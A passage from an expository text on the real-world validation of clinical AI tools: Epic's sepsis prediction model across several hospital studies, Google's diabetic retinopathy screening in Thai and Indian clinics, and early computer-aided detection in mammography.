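An early outside test was also fairly favourable. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One author worked for Epic. The AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. At a threshold of 5, the model found 66% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of 44%. Like Epic, the team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. By that definition, 18% of stays involved sepsis, and a high PPV is easier to reach when a condition is that common.

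Doctors who suspect sepsis usually measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In the Colorado data, the model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that the model did not run in their emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

### The 2021 validation at Michigan

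Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and excluded scores calculated after a patient's sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

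At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts on 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and the PPV was 12%. For every 1,000 patients, the figures work out as follows:

- 66 had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44.
- 934 did not have sepsis. The model flagged 159 of them.

Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That count includes only the first alert for each patient, so it understates the work of responding to every alert.

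Epic disputed the study, arguing that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital committee had chosen the study's threshold of 6 for use on the wards, and it lies within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

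The difference in definitions better explains the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. A later study by Cull and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues discuss, also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was accurate for its own label, but it didn't measure how well the model found sepsis early, which a hospital buying it for that purpose needed to know.

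### Scores from before and after doctors acted

A sepsis alert is useful if it arrives before a doctor has thought of sepsis. Version 1 of the model used medication orders as an input, so a doctor's order for antibiotics could raise the score and trigger an alert. In a validation study, such an alert still counts as a success if it comes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such alerts. The study used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy in three ways. The first calculation included every score up to discharge. The second included only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The third also excluded all scores from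 after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood).

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

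The PPV of 5% in the last row is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random when 4.9% of them develop sepsis. The restriction affects most cases, since doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

Part of the drop is probably due to the difficulty of predicting sepsis early in a stay, when there is less information to work with. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so reliance on doctors' actions probably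 accounts for the rest of the drop.

The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when the team excluded scores made after the blood culture order. Excluding scores made after the fluid order barely changed it. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this pattern fits the idea that the model was picking up their suspicion.

### Other hospitals and a pandemic

The model also performed poorly at some hospitals other than Michigan's. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other networked hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. Patients at such hospitals tend to be sicker, which makes those with sepsis harder to identify.

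*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with the two Michigan studies. The team, mostly from the New York health system Northwell Health, looked for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025 and found 22, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC, outside tests | Studies |
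|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care transfer or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The Deterioration Index's average accuracy nearly matched Epic's figure, so a tool from the same company, running in the same software, can keep its accuracy elsewhere. Individual results still varied widely, from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals.

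The sepsis model's pooled 0.65 draws on few independent sources. Nine of its eleven results come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years. Patel and colleagues did not include the favourable studies that used diagnosis codes. They warn that a hospital can't use an average to predict its own result, and the range from 0.54 to 0.72 is probably more useful to a buyer.

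The number of alerts can also change at a single hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed up nurses' reports that the model alerted too often when COVID-19 arrived, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. According to Fierce Healthcare, total daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, while patient numbers fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level (1.43 ÷ 0.65).

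Some of these alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 made many patients dangerously ill. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite the large difference in alerts. As with EuroSCORE, the AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researchers recommend watching the number of alerts as well, to protect staff from alert fatigue and to detect possible dataset shift.

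### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed the training label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, researchers count a body fluid culture together with antibiotics as evidence that doctors suspected an infection. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

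According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and is the largest outside test of the new model. Andrew Wong, who had led the 2021 validation, worked with researchers from the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients. The team collected live scores from 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of which involved sepsis.

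To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases left out (first-hour rule) | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
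| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new model performed better at every site and threshold. This improvement is hard to attribute to easier patients or a more lenient definition of sepsis, because the patients and the definition were the same for both versions.

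A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's alert threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases, 60%, as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would catch far fewer cases if it used 37, and staff at Emory would get many more false alerts with the threshold set at 14.

Even with the right threshold, most alerts are false. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model flagged about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not have it. Version 1 had wrongly flagged 159 per 1,000 at the same hospital in 2021. The comparison is rough because the two studies define sepsis differently, but Michigan's nurses may not have noticed much change in the number of false alarms.

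The first-hour rule in the table follows Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, has come back, because the scores are unreliable until then. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, that removed almost a third of all sepsis cases. If these cases counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would fall from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory to about 54%. Staff may have recognised many of these patients on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little. Even so, hospitals cannot rely on the model to cover all their sepsis cases.

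Much of the criticism of version 1's timing does not apply to version 2. When Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

The Sepsis-3 label limits what this result can show. A patient counts as a case only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the label excludes patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who are the people an alert could help most. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as confirming sepsis. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the launch, which suggests that this effect was small.

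### How much depends on the comparison

Dutta and colleagues silently ran a locally trained version 2 of the model at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and recorded 198,494 encounters. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores. The AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition that Medicare uses to grade hospitals, and 0.85 with the CDC's. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A vendor and a critic could therefore cite quite different figures for the same model over the same period, and both would be correct.

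The choice of patients matters as much as the definition. In more than two-thirds of the encounters, the patient visited the emergency department and went home. Most of these patients were at very low risk, so any reasonable model would rank them below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC with Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

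Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's timing test and concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower before treatment. Their figures for blood cultures and antibiotics support this. But when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the Sepsis-3 AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, so this restriction may have changed the mix of patients being compared as well.

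A more basic problem is that the model's measured accuracy depends on how it is scored. In a preprint from Tufts Medicine in Boston, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently for 31,951 hospital stays between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%). Three ways of scoring the model gave AUROCs of 0.86, 0.62 and 0.53.

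The highest figure comes from a patient-level evaluation, the usual method in medical journals, which gives each stay a single score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

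This method makes the model look better than it is because it uses information that nobody has at the bedside. If a patient's score triggers an alert on Monday but he doesn't develop sepsis until Thursday, when his score rises again, the evaluation uses Thursday's score, counts a success and ignores Monday's false alert. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

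A prediction-level evaluation tests the scores as staff would see them. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the team took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated the accuracy for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Under this method, the man's Monday alert counts as false. By the second day, most of the healthier patients have gone home, so the model has to pick out sepsis among patients who all look fairly ill. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

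The third figure accounts for muting, which hospitals use to reduce alert fatigue. After an alert, the software sends no more alerts about that patient for a set time, here eight hours. Suppose a woman triggers an alert at 8 a.m. and develops sepsis at 5 p.m. The alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours before the sepsis. Her score rises again at noon, five hours before onset, but the software can't send another alert until 4 p.m. Early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so muting tends to block alerts for the patients who need them most. With muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

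Wong and colleagues recommend muting for version 2, after finding that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts at their four sites. The Tufts results suggest that muting also has a drawback, but the calculation may overstate it. A nurse who checked a patient after an 8 a.m. alert might watch that patient more closely for the rest of the day, and muting a later alert would then do less harm than the AUROC implies.

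The Tufts team used Epic's general model without tuning it to their own patients, and they expect tuning would have improved the results. Other prediction-level figures for version 2 come from tuned models and are much higher: 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour window, and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four sites Wong and colleagues studied with a twelve-hour window.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also most likely to cross the threshold soon after arrival. When researchers pool scores from all hours, a model's measured performance improves if it ranks the first hours of a stay above later ones. Tuttle and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing patients at the same hour of their stay.

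The gap in alert quality is smaller. At the four tuned sites, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within twelve hours, which is close to the burden at Tufts. These counts would be more useful to a hospital planning its staffing than an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.92.

### Whether patients did better

These findings all concern accuracy. A model with many false alerts could still save lives if its true alerts led to earlier treatment, and a few studies have looked for this effect.

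The best evidence for version 1 comes from MetroHealth, which tested it more carefully than most hospitals. MetroHealth first ran the score silently in its emergency department for nine months, according to slides published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). At a threshold of 5, it would have flagged fewer than 12 patients a day. Among patients with a suspected infection, it identified 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care, with a PPV of 27%. Predicting a bad outcome in people whom doctors already suspect of having an infection is a different task from the one tested at Michigan, where the figures were far worse. The alert came before antibiotics only 53.6% of the time, so in almost half of cases it could not have led doctors to give them sooner.

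MetroHealth then randomised emergency patients into two groups. Doctors and pharmacists received the alert for one group, and the software hid it for the other. According to MetroHealth, flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert, and they had more days alive and out of hospital. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of two periods. But the trial covered only one emergency department, and days alive and out of hospital combines survival with length of stay, so the result doesn't show how many deaths the alert prevented.

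The pharmacists may have been important. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that they appreciated the system most, because it connected them to the doctors' decisions. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued that the Michigan study had evaluated the score in isolation, while his team had tested it as support for staff. Both results can be true, because a mediocre score may still help where a pharmacist is ready to act on each alert. A hospital that buys only the software should not expect the same benefit.

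Elsewhere, the alert did not speed up treatment, according to a small emergency-department study reported in Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022). Patients with a score of 6 or more received antibiotics after a median of 136 minutes, compared with 186 minutes for those with lower scores. But patients with high scores are usually more obviously ill, so doctors would probably have treated them sooner even without the alert.

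The most striking claim for version 1 comes from Cull and colleagues, who found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result, because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis and the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die before the alert is introduced. Afterwards, staff diagnose 50 additional mild cases, all of whom survive, and 20 patients again die. Without saving anyone, the alert would appear to have cut the death rate from 20% to 13% and the odds of death by 38%.

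The evidence is more favourable for two sepsis models from universities, TREWS from Johns Hopkins University and COMPOSER from the University of California San Diego. Wong and colleagues note that the AUROCs reported for both are generally higher than for Epic's version 2. Studies of each have also reported fewer deaths, but neither study assigned patients at random. For TREWS, Adams and colleagues compared patients whose clinicians promptly confirmed an alert with those whose clinicians did not. The two groups may have differed in how clear their symptoms were or how busy the ward was, and statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

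Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER by comparing patients before and after its launch in the emergency department. This design avoids selecting patients by how their doctors responded, but anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the result.

None of these studies shows that Epic's alerts injured patients. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead to needless antibiotics or draw staff away from patients the model missed, but they did not measure either effect. For version 2, the three large evaluations from 2026 measured only accuracy, and both Wong's and Dutta's teams call for research on how it affects patients.

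## Google's eye-screening system in Thai and Indian clinics

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease kept most of its accuracy when clinics in Thailand and India began using it, unlike Epic's first sepsis model, which was much less accurate in outside tests than in the company's own. The main problem was the photographs that Google's software rejected as too poor to grade.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Fluid can also collect in the centre of the retina, a condition called diabetic macular oedema. Severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy and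 macular oedema all threaten sight. Without treatment, half of eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, but laser treatment and injections greatly reduce that risk. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to catch the disease while treatment can still help.

Thailand had too few people to read retinal photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists worked in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to reach at least 60% of people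 with diabetes in each region, but it reached fewer than half of them each year.

### Validation on gradable photographs

Google's neural network grades the severity of retinopathy in a photograph and checks for macular oedema. It also scores whether the photograph is clear enough to grade. If that score is too low, the user gets no diagnosis.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, tested the network on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 Thai health regions. They compared it with the nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who graded photographs for the national programme. The network found 97% of the images with moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 73% for the human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with the graders' 98%.

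These figures cover 25,326 gradable images. The team excluded another 4,595, about 15% of the total, because the network, the human grader or both had judged them ungradable. It also excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases. The team acknowledged that both exclusions may have inflated the results. A clinic still has to decide what to do for a patient whose image can't be graded or who has another retinal disease.

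The team's method for establishing the correct answers also raised the network's score. If the network and the human grader agreed on an image, their shared grade usually counted as correct, even though both could be wrong. Retinal specialists checked a random 5% of these cases, and the team used the errors they found to estimate the results of a full check. The estimated sensitivity fell to 86% for the network and 61% for the human graders. The network still missed far fewer cases than the people it might replace, which was a good reason to try it in clinics.

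### Eleven clinics

Google researchers then studied how nurses used the software with patients. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they observed eye screenings and interviewed the nurses who ran them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A separate study of the software's accuracy was under way at the same time.

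*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics screened patients before the system arrived. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and first assessed the images herself or himself. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." If the photographs looked normal, the nurse emailed them to an ophthalmologist in a batch covering several weeks of patients, and the results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

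The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. Some nurses also hoped to learn from its grades, or to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' own readings.

The system sped up screening when it worked, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, whereas the model had been trained on high-quality photographs. The clinics also had to upload every image to Google's servers, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

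Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to travel to another clinic on another day to see an eye specialist. This was a burden for anyone without a car or who found it hard to take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Before the AI system, a remote ophthalmologist might have accepted the same photograph and spared the patient the trip.

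### What the rejection rule protects

Rejecting poor photographs makes medical sense because a blurred or dark area may hide signs of disease, and the cause of the blur may itself need treatment. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested a different AI system, Medios, on 587 people in Dominica without such a rule. Medios normally prompts the user to retake a poor photograph, but the team ran it only after screening had ended, so it graded every image regardless of quality.

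A human grader had judged both eyes ungradable in 52 of these people, so all 52 needed to see an ophthalmologist. Medios would have referred 32 of them and sent 20 home. Its sensitivity was 77.5% for the whole group and 81.4% without those 52 people. Kemp and colleagues consider the higher figure a better measure of the algorithm, but they say a screening programme has to count everyone.

Google's rule avoids these false reassurances. It also usually raises the published accuracy, because validation studies normally calculate sensitivity and specificity only from the images that the software accepts, and a stricter quality threshold excludes more of the difficult ones. But nurses have to take more photographs and patients have to make more trips, and the accuracy figures don't include this extra work and travel.

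It is unclear how strict the threshold for rejecting images should be. In the Thai validation, specialists reviewed about 1,000 images on which the network and the human grader disagreed about gradability, and agreed with the network on 71% of them. Some of the photographs that nurses thought were fine may therefore have been unusable. But the disagreements included both images that only the network rejected and images that only the grader rejected, so the result doesn't show that the network rejected the right number.

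### The Thai prospective study

A much larger accuracy study ran alongside the fieldwork. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its results immediately, and a retinal specialist later checked every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists provided the correct answers.

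In live use, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. The specialists who checked the images had a similar specificity but a sensitivity of only 84.8%. The software had done slightly better on stored photographs, with a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 98.2% for the same group of conditions.

The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for reasons including retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and ungradable images. According to the review in Retinal Physician, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images. The review does not explain the range, which probably reflects differences between clinics. At 39%, a clinic that referred everyone with a rejected image would send many patients elsewhere without a screening result.

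The study did not settle whether patients were better off. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary published with it, calls several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven". One was that patients would be more likely to attend a referral if they heard about it immediately. The commentary also notes that more referrals do little good if the local health system has no specialists to see the patients.

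### The evaluation in India

The most favourable evidence comes from southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals had used the software to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, measured the software's accuracy in routine use. They randomly sampled images about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, collecting 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

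For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so by the study's count every patient with severe or proliferative disease was referred. Results were slightly worse for sight-threatening disease as a whole because the software missed some cases of macular oedema, and 3.7% of patients in this wider group were not referred.

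The software rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among people over 60, the software rejected 32.5% of images, compared with 14.9% among younger people. Cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully may explain the higher rate in older patients.

Rejected images also help to explain the perfect referral record. The ophthalmologists found 146 severe or proliferative cases, but the software missed four and had a reported sensitivity of 97.0%, which implies that the calculation included only about 134 cases. The software had probably rejected the other 12 images, and those patients qualified for referral because their photographs were ungradable. If these 12 counted as undetected, sensitivity would be about 89%. Referring patients with ungradable photographs therefore seems to have caught some seriously ill people, as the rule's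 designers intended.

The authors included employees of Google and of Verily, a health company that began inside Google, and both companies were partners in the screening programme. The study kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists reached a consensus. The excluded images were probably harder than average, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat high. The study found no missed referrals among the severe cases, but there were only 146 of them, so the true miss rate could be up to about 2%. Still, the sample was random and came from ordinary clinics, including rural ones, which makes it stronger evidence than most developers have published about a tool in use.

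### Referrals per 1,000 people

The Indian counts allow an estimate of how many referrals come from rejected photographs. Suppose 1,000 people each have one photograph, the software grades the photographs as it graded the Indian sample, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph is ungradable or shows macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy.

| Software's result | People referred per 1,000 |
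|---|---|
| Image ungradable for retinopathy | 209 |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 149 |
| Macular oedema with mild or no retinopathy | 0 to 51 |
| Total | 358 to 409 |

The third row is a range because Brant and colleagues did not report how many people with macular oedema also had moderate retinopathy. Rejected photographs account for more than half of the referrals regardless of that number.

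Far fewer of the serious cases are found among people with rejected images than among those referred for retinopathy. By the ophthalmologists' grades, about 30 of the 149 people referred for retinopathy have severe or proliferative disease. Among the 209 with rejected images, about three do, plus any whose photographs the ophthalmologists couldn't read either. If the software had rejected only as many images as the ophthalmologists did, there would have been nearly 80 fewer rejections per 1,000 people.

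Real programmes photograph both eyes, and in India one ungradable eye was enough for a referral. The figure would stay at 209 if poor images always affected both eyes together, and would rise to about 374 if each eye's image failed independently. Retakes would lower it, because some rejected images in the sample may have been first attempts that a technician then replaced. The Thai clinics referred 315 people per 1,000 for all reasons, so the total in the table is somewhat high.

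Follow-up studies elsewhere suggest that many people with ungradable photographs have no serious eye disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% again had ungradable images. A US study of American Indians and Alaska Natives, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, looked at 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. Doctors recorded severe retinopathy in 0.6%, proliferative retinopathy in 2.6% and macular oedema in 2.9%. The rate of sight-threatening disease was not substantially higher than among patients with usable photographs.

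A specialist would therefore find nothing urgent in most patients whose images were rejected, but would find serious disease in a few. Ignoring rejected images would be unsafe, so it makes more sense to follow up with these patients in a less burdensome way than sending them all to a specialist.

### Better photographs and a second look

During the Thai fieldwork, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable image. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the image remotely, along with the patient's medical records. Beede credits this change with reducing unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, though she gives no figures. The reviews also required some of the specialist work that the software was meant to save. Google's team was considering other changes, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the network to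 handle imperfect images.

In India, technicians took up to three photographs of each eye. If none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* suggests that such drops help. Doctors photographed 700 people with a hand-held camera, and the share with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% before the drops to 11.4% afterwards. Human graders judged those images, so the benefit might be smaller with Google's stricter software. The drops also take time to work and blur patients' vision for several hours.

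A clinic can also lower the quality threshold for photographs. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set it high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, but that each institution could in principle choose its own. Rejecting a photograph matters little at a hospital with ophthalmologists on site, because a doctor can examine the patient there, but at a remote diabetes clinic a rejection may cost the patient a day's wages. No study has yet shown how many extra cases a lower threshold would miss, so a clinic would need to test this on its own patients first.

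The Medios system in Dominica can run on a smartphone without an internet connection, which avoids the upload delays that slow connections cause.

### Results from 2026

Google's screening programme has continued to grow. In March 2026, Hassidim and Chou announced in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the company and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than one million screenings, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. They gave no new figures for accuracy, rejected images or patients' eyesight. The number of screenings shows that clinics find the system usable, but it doesn't measure how many people the system has saved from blindness.

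The 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes stronger evidence for other eye-screening systems. In England, researchers tested eight systems on 201,438 routine screening visits. All eight found at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. In the English model, a human grader checks each flagged image before anyone refers the patient, so a false alarm takes up staff time but doesn't send the patient on an unnecessary journey. Beede's team adopted a similar arrangement in Thailand.

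The review also cites a randomised trial of AI screening in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an immediate AI examination completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had their eyes examined. An immediate result can therefore get more people screened, though the trial mainly compared completed examinations, not eyesight. The low figure for ordinary referrals also suggests that many patients sent to another clinic after a rejected photograph may never go.

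## Computer help in reading mammograms and performing colonoscopies

In breast and bowel screening, a doctor normally examines the images and the software marks places that may deserve a closer look, whereas Google's eye-screening software grades each photograph itself. What happens to the patient then depends on how the doctor responds. A mark may lead a radiologist to notice a tumour or to call back a healthy woman. The radiologist may also search less carefully where there is no mark.

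### The first marking systems

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The FDA first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for it. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

In a reader study, radiologists read a stored set of images with and without the tool. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) used mammograms from 120 women whose screening result had been negative. In 31 of them, doctors found breast cancer before the next screening. With CAD, 19 radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers, up from 32.2% without it. They also would have recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer for more tests, up from 16.9%. All 19 would have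 recalled more women with CAD than without it.

That works out at about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in a sample where a quarter of the women had cancer. If 7 in 1,000 had it, which is closer to the rate in ordinary screening, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce about 100 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. This estimate is rough, because the cancers in the sample were unusually difficult and radiologists may recall women more readily when no real patient is waiting.

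The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per woman and marked something on 82% of the cancer-free mammograms. It marked the site of the tumour in only 16 of the 31 cancers. Radiologists therefore had to dismiss nearly all the marks, much as nurses had to dismiss most sepsis alerts, and an unmarked area could still contain a tumour.

CAD did worse in ordinary clinics. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community mammography clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 study in which CAD led to more recalls of healthy women without raising sensitivity. The invasive tumours that radiologists found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those they found without it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found that CAD did not improve accuracy.

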